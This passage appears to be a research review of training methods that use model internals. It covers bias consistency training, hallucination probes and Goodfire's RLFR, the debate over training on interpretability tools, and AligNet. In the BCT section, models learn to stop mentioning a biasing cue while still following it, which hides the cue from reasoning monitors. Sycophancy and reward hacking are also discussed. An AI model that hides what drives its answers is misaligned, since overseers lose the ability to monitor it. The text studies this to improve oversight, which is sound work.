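Africa and Mani also suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. Their sycophantic models nearly always answered with the same mixture of praise and confirmation, whereas reward hacking took many forms that were easier to disrupt. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but stayed almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Developers therefore have more reason to check a model's clean answers before consistency training if it is a base model. Africa and Mani recommend testing both kinds of model for faults again afterwards.

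### When a model stops mentioning the bias

Even with good clean answers, BCT can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A model that reasons in writing may note that the user prefers A before choosing A, which helps anyone monitoring the reasoning. The clean answer never mentions the user's preference, so BCT trains the model to leave it out. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn to stop mentioning the preference while still being biased by it.

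Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B were trained with BCT on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested on very hard questions with this and five other kinds of misleading cue. When adding a cue still switched the answer to the suggested one, both models mentioned the cue much less often than before training, even for kinds of cue they had not seen in training. Control models trained only on clean prompts kept mentioning it about as often as before, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the drop.

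The proposed remedy, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning and compares only how often the model follows the cue. It samples 128 answers to each version of a question. If $T_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ follows the cue and 0 otherwise, an answer to the wrapped prompt earns

$$r_i=-(p_{\text{wrapped}}-p_{\text{clean}})\,(T_i-p_{\text{wrapped}}),$$

where each $p$ is the share of answers that match the suggestion. With rates of 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns +0.14. Whether the answer mentions the cue makes no difference to the reward.

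BCT reduced bias more than RMCT did on the kind of cue used in training. On the other kinds, the two methods reduced bias equally well in Llama, but only RMCT produced a clear average reduction in GPT-OSS. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any of these other cues, although GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it had to generate 16,384 answers to them. RMCT is still output-level feedback, and it addresses the problem by scoring less of the output, without using activations.

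The drop in mentions may overstate how much BCT teaches models to hide a bias. On questions this hard, models often guess, and some answers switch to the suggested option by chance. Suppose a cue changes 30 answers, the model mentions it in 24 of them, and another 10 answers switch by chance without a mention. The mention rate is 24/40, or 60%. If training reduces the 30 answers to 10, the model mentions the cue in 8 of them, and 10 answers still switch by chance, the rate falls to 8/20, or 40%, although the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the answers it changed. Chance switches can't easily account for the whole drop, because RMCT reduced Llama's bias on the untrained cues about as much as BCT did, and its mentions did not fall significantly.

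Imran and colleagues expect ACT to cause the same problem as BCT, because a model whose activations match those on the clean prompt may be less likely to mention the cue. They did not test this. ACT does not directly train the wording of the answer, so its effect could be weaker than BCT's.

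## Hallucination: rewards read from a model's own activations

A sycophantic model gives a wrong answer because a user suggested it, but language models also make false statements that nobody suggested, called hallucinations. A model writing a film star's biography may invent her mother's name and state it as confidently as her date of birth. The text doesn't show whether the model never learned the name or learned it and wrote something else.

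### Ignorance and unused knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They put trivia questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and collected six responses to each question. They counted a model as knowing the right answer if all six responses contained it and as ignorant if none did, and they set aside the questions in between.

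They then repeated the known questions with a changed prompt. The harshest version began with three wrong answers to other questions, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. The mildest asked for factual and precise answers. Depending on the model and the prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers to known questions were wrong, and the range was 4% to 12% with the mildest prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the arctic fox after the instruction to be factual. The instruction may not have caused the errors, because the first test showed the model three worked examples and this prompt showed only one.

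Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to be accurate regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models had made despite knowing the answer, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. The first range is probably somewhat inflated, because a small prompt change had already flipped the answers to these questions, and another would flip some of them back regardless of its content. The gap is still large, which fits the idea that a prompt can help a model use knowledge it already has but cannot supply knowledge it lacks.

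The two faults also call for different training. If a model has the knowledge, a reward for correct answers can teach it to use that knowledge more often. If it lacks the knowledge, it can be right only by luck, and it should look the fact up or say that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays better than declining when

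$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=0$, guessing never scores lower than declining, so a plain outcome reward trains a model to guess even when its answer is probably wrong. With $c=1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. To follow that rule, it needs an internal estimate of $p$ that affects what it writes.

Training data for this purpose has to fit the model. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions both could answer correctly. The sets of questions they got wrong under the new prompts overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.36 (1 would mean identical sets). They also used a linear probe to sort one model's answers into correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong from lack of knowledge. Its accuracy was 60% to 70% with the harshest prompt and about 50% with the others, compared with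 33% for guessing.

### Probes that pick out the right answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They let four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely, and marked each answer right or wrong to train the probes. The probes were most accurate on activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

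The table compares these probes with simpler signals by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| AUC | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Output score of the least likely answer token | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
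| Probe on the last token of the text | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer was always the best method. It was far better than asking the model, but sometimes only slightly better than the ordinary output scores, as on trivia with Llama.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This changed accuracy little on questions the model usually answered correctly. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, or alternated between the two. On such questions, the probe could identify a correct answer from the activations even though the model seldom gave it.

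This is half of the evidence needed to show a readout failure. The other half would be that changing the activations makes the model answer correctly, which Orgad and colleagues did not test. They present the probe as a diagnostic tool. A probe trained on one dataset was rarely better than output scores at detecting errors in another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as answering factual questions. There may therefore be no single internal marker for truth that developers could train on.

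### Recall or truth

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) raised a more basic challenge. It distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from those that don't. Suppose a politician made her career in Chicago but was born elsewhere, and a model says she was born in Chicago. The false answer comes from a strong association between her name and the city, and according to the paper the model recalls it by much the same internal process as a true fact. The activations for such errors overlap with those for correct answers, so a probe has difficulty telling them apart. Errors with no such association, such as a birthplace made up for someone the model barely knows, have different activations and are easier to detect. The paper concludes that the activations reflect whether the model is recalling something, which usually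 but not always coincides with truth.

A result from Orgad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict what kind of error it would make if it answered a trivia question 30 times. The probes were much better at identifying questions that produced many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90) than questions that kept producing the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

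Simhi and colleagues' test for ignorance also fails to distinguish ignorance from a settled mistake. A model that firmly associates the politician with Chicago gives that answer all six times, so the test would count it as lacking the knowledge. But the model will not decline to answer, as an ignorant model should, because its internal estimate of $p$ is high. It has a false belief, meaning a stored association that it treats as fact, and correcting that takes new information.

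*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a further obstacle to training a model to report what it knows. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras, and developers train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The system might learn to report what its own internal model of the vault contains, or to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. Both policies give the same answer and get the same reward whenever the person judges correctly. They differ only if something has fooled the person, such as a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and then the person's label favours the second policy. Training on answers therefore gives the first policy no advantage, and more labels from the same evaluator don't help. Probes have part of the same problem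 because they also learn from labels that people supply.

### Training Gemma on probe scores

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has nevertheless used such probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model that Google released in 2025. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

To collect labels, Prasad and colleagues first had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported. For the rest, it had too little information or its two verdicts disagreed. A typical answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of which were unsupported and counted as false. Gemini also graded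 hundreds of thousands of Gemma's attempts to repair its false claims. The researchers then trained four probes on these labels, all of which read the original Gemma's activations.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | 0.88 |
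| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that was wrong | 0.88 |

In each training step, Gemma writes answers to a batch of prompts. The localisation probe divides the text into claims, and the classification probe flags those it scores at 0.7 or more. The probes catch fewer errors than you might expect from an AUC of 0.94, partly because the localisation probe's mistakes carry over. On the trained model's answers to test prompts, together they found 61% of the false claims, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false.

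Gemma then receives each flagged claim in a separate prompt, which describes it as a possible error in a student's work. It can maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation to match. When one answer described Babe Ruth as a 12-time World Series champion, the trained model corrected the number to seven. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the claims that Gemini had found to be false, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

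The correction and retraction probes supply the reward. For a correction, the reward is the probe's estimate $s$ of the probability that it succeeded. For a retraction, it is

$$r=0.65\cdot\operatorname{clip}(s-\lambda,\;0.1,\;0.95),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+0.2\,(q-0.4),$$

where clip keeps the number between the two limits and $q$ is the current share of retractions. If $s=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a retraction earns 0.455, while a correction with the same score earns 0.8. Retracting is easier than correcting, so $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% and makes them less profitable. This adjustment seems to have been necessary. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted half of the false claims that the probes had found and corrected fewer than 3%. By step 96, it retracted 21% and corrected 10%.

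A frozen copy of Gemma also checks each continuation. Illegible or badly formatted continuations get a reward of −0.2, and those that are vague or don't do what they claim get 0.

Finally, to update the weights, the algorithm samples 32 continuations for each flagged claim and compares their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. Each of the 360 updates used 32,768 continuations. The reward applied only to the attempts to repair the original answers, not to the answers themselves.

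### What the trained weights contribute

Prasad and colleagues' main result is that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58%, measured with the probes running while the trained model writes. When the probes flag a claim, the system generates 32 continuations, decides by majority vote whether to correct or retract the claim, and inserts the continuation that the relevant probe scores highest. The model then continues from there.

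To calculate the reduction, the researchers count the false claims that are left in an average answer:

$$\text{left}=G+F-R .$$

$G$ is the number of false claims in the text, $F$ is the number of true claims that the system wrongly corrects or retracts, and $R$ is the number of false claims that it successfully corrects or retracts. For the full system, $G + F - R$ is 9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1 = 7.4. The table applies the same calculation to the paper's results for other set-ups.

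| Set-up | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes and one continuation per flagged claim | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes and one continuation per flagged claim | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with probes and the best of 32 continuations | 7.4 | 58% |

Running the trained weights like any other model would give the 10% reduction. The share of claims that were false fell from about 28% to 25%. The model still made about as many claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before), so it did not improve by saying less. The effect is modest but interesting, because training had rewarded only repairs and first drafts improved too.

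Running the probes on the original model reduced hallucinations by 31% without reinforcement learning, mostly because the model made fewer errors later in the same answer. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the work on the company's website, suggests that the model stops building on an early mistake and that seeing its own corrections makes it more careful. With the trained model, inserting repairs into the text lowered false claims from 15.8 to 9.6. The answers also contained about 4 fewer claims in total, which would account for roughly 1 of the 6 false claims avoided.

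The repairs themselves account for about 13 of the full system's 58 percentage points. A repaired claim counts as removed although it stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction. Readers may find several such corrections in one answer tiresome. In about 3% of answers, the repairs derailed the text. In one, the user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case. The model wrongly said it knew of no case by that name, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

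Other abilities hardly changed. Across ten standard tests, the largest loss was 2 points, on MMLU. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers without repairs and chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them.

### Baselines and cost

The case for reading activations depends on how well other sources of reward work, and Prasad and colleagues tested one of them, Gemma's own written grades. For each detected error, they sampled 256 repairs from the original Gemma and selected one. Repairs selected by Gemma's written grades, on a scale from 1 to 10, succeeded 22% of the time, and those selected using the probes succeeded 34% of the time. A single repair with no selection succeeded 17% of the time. Gemma's activations evidently carried information about repair quality that its written grades did not express.

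This comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on about 630,000 repairs graded by Gemini, while Gemma wrote its grades without such training. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same grades, which the paper does not include. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe on existing features needs less data and has less capacity to learn the wrong thing, which is plausible, but this experiment does not test it.

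The researchers report two other attempts from earlier in the project. Training against Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded corrections raised its rate of successful corrections by only 2% to 4%, and they dropped the idea because a larger run would have cost too much. They did not repeat either experiment under the final conditions, so both results are weak evidence.

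The probes' clearest advantage is their lower cost. Scoring the first 300 steps with Gemini and web search would have cost at least 32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064 in search fees. Running the reward pipeline took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, which comes to about $3,800, or roughly 90 times less. (Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure, about $2,500 for all 360 steps.) But the probes also depend on Gemini's labels. Grading the roughly 660,000 repairs in their dataset would cost about $23,000 at one search each. With that included, the probes are about 13 times cheaper for a single run. Later runs can reuse the labels, which increases the ratio.

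All of these results come from Goodfire, which markets a platform for designing models with interpretability tools. It tested one model on one kind of prompt, with three random seeds. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently would affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 of its labels by hand. A replication by another group, with a different model and grader, would be stronger evidence for the method than more runs of the same pipeline.

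### Why the rewards come from a frozen copy

Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable. Prasad and colleagues therefore take the reward from the original Gemma, whose weights never change. The model in training writes a repair $y$ to prompt $x$, the frozen copy reads the text, and the probe $g$ scores the frozen copy's activations:

$$r(x,y)=g\big(h_{\theta_0}(x,y)\big),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

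The weights being trained, $\theta$, affect the reward only through the words of $y$, and no gradient passes through the probe. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing what the model writes.

This makes RLFR a borderline case between the two approaches. Of the ways to use a model's internals, it is the one that turns a probe's reading into a reward. But the probe reads a copy of the model, and together they work as a reward model that takes in text and returns a number. The update is ordinary reinforcement learning on outputs. RLFR shows that activations can be a good source of reward, but it does not test whether training should act on the activations of the model being trained, as activation consistency training does.

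The probes seem to have kept working after training. The monitoring probes found 62% of false claims when reading the original model's activations and 61% when reading the trained model's. Training did not reward or penalise these two probes' scores, so the two probes that supplied the reward are a better test. Choosing repairs by their scores gave the same success rate whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, which suggests that training left the relevant features in place.

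The probes' scores were also less useful for choosing repairs after training. Choosing the best of 32 raised the success rate from 17% to 31% for the original model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained model. The trained model had probably already learned most of what the probes could select for. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change these results.

### False beliefs or unused doubt

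The results suggest that RLFR did little to repair false beliefs. After training, the model successfully corrected about 17% of the false claims that the probes had found and retracted another 36%. In a retraction, the model says it can't vouch for a claim, which doesn't require knowing the truth. Some corrections recovered facts that Gemma had but had misstated, such as Babe Ruth's seven titles. Others avoided the missing fact. In one, the model replaced an invented road accident with a general statement about the causes of blood loss, and Gemini counted this as fixed.

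If the 2025 challenge is right, errors that rest on a strong false association are also the ones the probes are least likely to flag. The probes would miss the politician's supposed birthplace, for example. If a probe did flag it, the reward for correcting it would come from activations with the same false association. Goodfire did not report a separate detection rate for such errors, although Gemini's labels would help identify them.

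More plausibly, the model learned to act on doubt it already represented. Goodfire gives several possible reasons why a model might not do so by default. Ordinary post-training may reward making things up confidently, because checking facts is expensive. The model may not have determined whether the task calls for facts or fiction. Or the mechanism that checks a fact may have little connection to the one that writes the sentence. This last case would be a readout failure in the sense used here.

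But the probes, rather than the model, select which claims to question, and the trained model almost never stands by a claim they flag. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that a probe wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained practically none, because the training rules reward corrections and retractions but not standing by a claim. The model has learned to treat a flag as proof of an error, so it wrongly changes or retracts about one true claim per answer. Rewarding it for maintaining true claims would probably help.

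Only the 10% reduction without probes could show the model acting on its own doubt, and even that could have other explanations, such as a general shift towards safer statements. Simhi and colleagues' procedure could help test this. Researchers would ask the original model about each fact six times, sort the facts into known, unknown and consistently wrong, and then check which kind of error became rarer after training. If the gains came mainly from known facts, training would have repaired readout. If they came mainly from unknown facts, it would have made the model more cautious. A lasting change in the consistently wrong answers would be evidence of corrected beliefs.

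### The dispute over training on internals

Goodfire presents RLFR as the first demonstration of a larger plan. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist Thomas McGrath, argues that developers now train models by guess and check: they choose data, train, evaluate and try again. The essay proposes to look at what each example would teach before the model learns it. One tool is a score for each feature $k$ of a sparse autoencoder,

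$$a_k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}\,(d_k\cdot g_t),$$

where $z_{k,t}$ is the feature's activity at token $t$, $d_k$ is its direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. A large score, positive or negative, means that the example pushes on that feature. For a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang, the features with large scores include some for mathematics and some for talking like a pirate. A developer could then keep the first lesson and discard the second.

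The essay calls this "intentional design". Its best argument is that models learn things from datasets that nobody intended, as emergent misalignment showed, and that developers can't anticipate them all. It cites concept ablation fine-tuning as one inspiration. It also concedes that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, and it doesn't describe the other algorithms that it says work. Much of the proposal is therefore still unsupported, and the company making it would profit from it.

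Critics object that developers need interpretability as an independent check on models trained by other methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discusses using it this way, as a test set. A test set is informative because the model was not trained on it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the objection most strongly in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which argues that developers should never train on the methods they use to find out what a model is doing. On this view, making a chatbot somewhat more truthful does not justify losing a check that might one day be the only warning of a dangerous model.

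In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods and notes that safety researchers, including him, already work on them. He does not claim to know whether using them on frontier models would do more good than harm. He argues that they might help a great deal with safety, and that it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out. The critics could be right about deployment and the research would still be reasonable, because experiments on small models don't compromise the tests used to check deployed ones.

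Goodfire accepts that the tension is real and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they need to take little compute, as probes and sparse autoencoders do. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slower and more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model's activations. Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the two groups can be. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical.

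RLFR gives this side some evidence, since the probes still worked after 360 updates. But hallucination is a favourable case, because Goodfire could check the probes by having Gemini look up each claim on the web. The critics worry most about properties such as deceptive intent, which can't be checked with a similar lookup. If a probe for one of those properties became less reliable during training, developers would need another way to notice, and the main candidate is the tests that the critics want to leave untouched.

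## Training vision models on human judgements of similarity

Goodfire computed its rewards from activations but used them to score what the model wrote. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the representation itself. Its method, AligNet, changes which pictures an image model represents as similar so that its similarities match people's judgements. *Nature* published the paper in 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems.

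Image models tend to be good at close comparisons, such as those between dog breeds, and worse at broad ones. ViT-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, places lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, rather than near other animals. This can happen even if the model's vector for a lizard contains everything needed to recognise one. But someone who uses a picture of a lizard to teach the model the category "animal" will probably find that it labels plants as animals too.

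### What an odd-one-out choice reveals

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Given a lizard, a fern and a dog, most people would presumably pick the fern. A model's choice can be read from its vectors. If $x_i$ is the vector for picture $i$, the similarity of two pictures is $S_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$. The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. The probability of pairing pictures $a$ and $b$ from a triplet $i,j,k$ is

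$$q_{ab}=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

As a toy example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for animal features and the second for leafy green texture. The lizard is $(1,1)$, the fern $(0,2)$ and the dog $(1,0)$. The lizard's similarity is 2 to the fern and 1 to the dog, and the fern and the dog have a similarity of 0. The model pairs the lizard with the dog 24% of the time. Doubling the first number and halving the second in every vector lowers the lizard's similarity to the fern to 0.5 and raises its similarity to the dog to 4. The similarity between the fern and the dog stays at 0, and the model now pairs the lizard with the dog 95% of the time.

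A person who picks the fern as the odd one out tells us that the lizard and the dog should be more similar to each other than either is to the fern, but not by how much. One choice therefore constrains the vectors very little. But each picture can appear in many triplets, and far fewer arrangements of the vectors fit a large set of choices.

### From human choices to new weights

AligNet starts from THINGS, a public dataset with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. The researchers first fitted a teacher model to these choices. They took a large version of SigLIP, an image encoder that had learned to match pictures with text, and left its weights unchanged. They only learned a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn each of its vectors $x$ into $Wx+b$, by minimising

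$$\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_{s,k}\log\frac{p_{s,k}}{q_{s,k}}+\lambda\,\lVert W-\bar w I\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $k$ runs over the three possible pairs in triplet $s$, $q_{s,k}$ is the model's probability of choosing pair $k$, and $p_{s,k}$ is the probability that people would choose it. A separate statistical model estimates $p_{s,k}$, because a single recorded choice doesn't show how divided people would be.

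The second term is a penalty that helps preserve local structure, meaning which pictures are each other's nearest neighbours. $\bar w$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries and $I$ is the identity matrix, so the term is zero when $W$ stretches every direction equally and leaves all neighbours as they were. In the toy example, the change that brought the lizard closer to the dog also halved every difference in texture. This makes two species of lizard that differ only in texture harder to tell apart, and the penalty limits this effect.

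The fitted teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of the THINGS test triplets, up from 44.2%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest achievable score is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

The researchers then sorted ImageNet's training pictures into clusters of similar vectors and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labelled each triplet with probabilities for its three pairs, so people didn't have to judge them. Students trained on random triplets instead were clearly worse.

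Finally, they trained other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1B\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3}t_{s,k}\log\frac{t_{s,k}}{u_{s,k}}+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

$B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $t_{s,k}$ is the teacher's probability and $u_{s,k}$ is the student's, computed from the similarities between its own vectors. The last term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$, again to preserve detail. The loss uses no class labels or text. It applies to the student's final vectors, but backpropagation also changes earlier layers, where the effects were smaller.

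The teacher was necessary. When the researchers fine-tuned students directly on the THINGS choices, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet nearly always fell below that of the original model. These students also matched human choices on THINGS less closely than AligNet students did, probably because they overfitted to the 1,854 pictures.

### Agreement at coarse and fine levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Each coarse triplet shows three different kinds of thing, and each fine triplet shows three members of one category. The table gives the share of triplets on which a model made the same choice as most people. As a control, they also trained students on a version of the teacher that had not been fitted to human choices.

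| Agreement with people (%) | Coarse: original | Coarse: control | Coarse: AligNet | Fine: original | Fine: control | Fine: AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| ViT-L, trained on labels | 35.5 | 57.8 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| DINOv1, trained on pictures alone | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2, trained on pictures alone | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
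| SigLIP, trained on pictures and text | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |

The gains were largest for coarse triplets, where the original models were weakest. For the two classifiers trained on labels, the control produced about two thirds of the coarse gain, so much of their improvement came from copying a better encoder. For DINOv1 and the smaller SigLIP, the control produced only about a quarter, and it made DINOv2 worse, so the human choices had a large effect of their own. On a third kind of triplet, with two pictures from one category and one from another, most models were already close to people.

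A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9% of the coarse triplets, less often than any AligNet model did. Individuals often differ from the majority, whereas a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%, so the models' higher scores don't mean that they judge similarity better than people do.

The researchers also fitted only $W$ and $b$ to each student, with its weights frozen, which helps locate the original fault. This raised SigLIP's coarse agreement to 68.2%, practically the same as full AligNet training. SigLIP's vectors already contained the broad categories but gave them too little weight, much as the networks that last-layer retraining repaired had given too little weight to the bird. ViT-B reached only 41.0% this way, so its features needed changes that no linear transformation of its final vectors could provide.

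Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from almost zero to between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers also picked 200 pairs of pictures on which the AligNet and control versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar their content was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet model's similarities and −0.12 with the control's. The control seemed to respond more to colour and style. Because the pairs were chosen for disagreement, the two models would differ less on ordinary pictures.

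### Learning from few examples and coping with new data

To test whether fitting a representation to human judgement also helps with other tasks, the researchers froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its vectors, using one labelled picture per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain they highlight is a 2.7-fold rise in DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

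Most of this improvement did not come from human judgement, because the control students, whose teacher was unaligned, improved nearly as much. AligNet did better than the control in 80 of 110 combinations, a statistically significant but small advantage. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the few-shot gain to the teacher and the distillation method.

The researchers used BREEDS to test how models handle distribution shift. In BREEDS, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet helped every model on all four BREEDS tests. The human choices may matter more here, because the teacher's original encoder also improved when they trained it on the AligNet triplets. It had no stronger encoder to copy, so the gain must have come from the human choices or from the triplet training itself. Running the unaligned control on BREEDS would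 separate these two explanations.

A network trained from random weights on only the AligNet triplets did about as well as the pretrained models on two of the BREEDS tests. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP. Networks evidently learn broad categories from the triplets much better than narrow ones.

Robustness improved too, though less evenly. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The average gains were below 2 points for blurred or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse.

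Agreement with people might also make features easier to interpret, which would help anyone trying to edit them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features from six image models or to point to where they would be active. Models that agreed more with people on THINGS had more interpretable features, with a correlation of 0.84 for the pointing task, while agreement on fine distinctions made no clear difference. Six models provide only weak evidence, and the result is hard to reconcile with the AligNet paper. In that paper, DINOv2 agreed with people far more than the label-trained ViT-B did, but Colin and colleagues found DINOv2 among the least interpretable models and ViT-B the most interpretable. The two teams may have used different versions of ViT-B.

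### When alignment costs something

Bringing members of a category closer together helps a model learn the category, but it can remove differences that another task needs. Without a term to protect local structure, an earlier transformation by some of the same researchers matched human judgements slightly better but did worse on other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) also notes that naive transformations towards human judgement worsen performance on other tasks.

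With its safeguards, AligNet caused only small losses. DINOv1 had the best agreement with people on fine triplets before training and did not improve on them. It also became less than one percentage point worse at judging which distorted image patch looks closer to an original. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that starts from a higher level, gained little or lost accuracy on the ImageNet robustness tests. Developers with a strong encoder therefore have less to gain and should check its performance on the tasks they care about.

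The kind of human judgement also matters. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* summarises work by Sundaram and colleagues (2024) on models aligned using DreamSim, a measure of image similarity built by fine-tuning vision models on people's similarity judgements. Those models improved at counting objects, outlining them and finding a particular object in other pictures. These tasks depend on layout and detail as well as broad categories, so the AligNet results can't be assumed to hold for other forms of alignment with people, or vice versa.

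### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed vector, but people's sense of similarity changes with what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context will pair the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pair the dog with the cart because both pictures contain an animal. No fixed set of three vectors can produce both pairings.

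To allow for this, Born and colleagues trained a small network that reads the context picture $c$ and produces a matrix $A_c$, which changes how much each direction counts:

$$S_{ij\mid c}=\tilde x_i^\top A_c\,\tilde x_j .$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is a transformed vector for picture $i$, scaled to length 1. In the toy example, a picture of a deer might increase the weight of animal features, and a picture of a forest might increase the weight of leafy texture. The method predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than one without context, and it helped both AligNet models and ordinary ones.

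The size of this gain partly reflects how the researchers built their triplets. Participants saw a central picture and selected the two of eight surrounding pictures most similar to it. The researchers then combined those two with one of the other six and counted that one as the odd one out, although participants had never chosen an odd one out themselves. The central picture therefore determined the right answer, which put a model that ignored it at a disadvantage. The result shows that context can reverse a judgement but not how often it does so in ordinary viewing.

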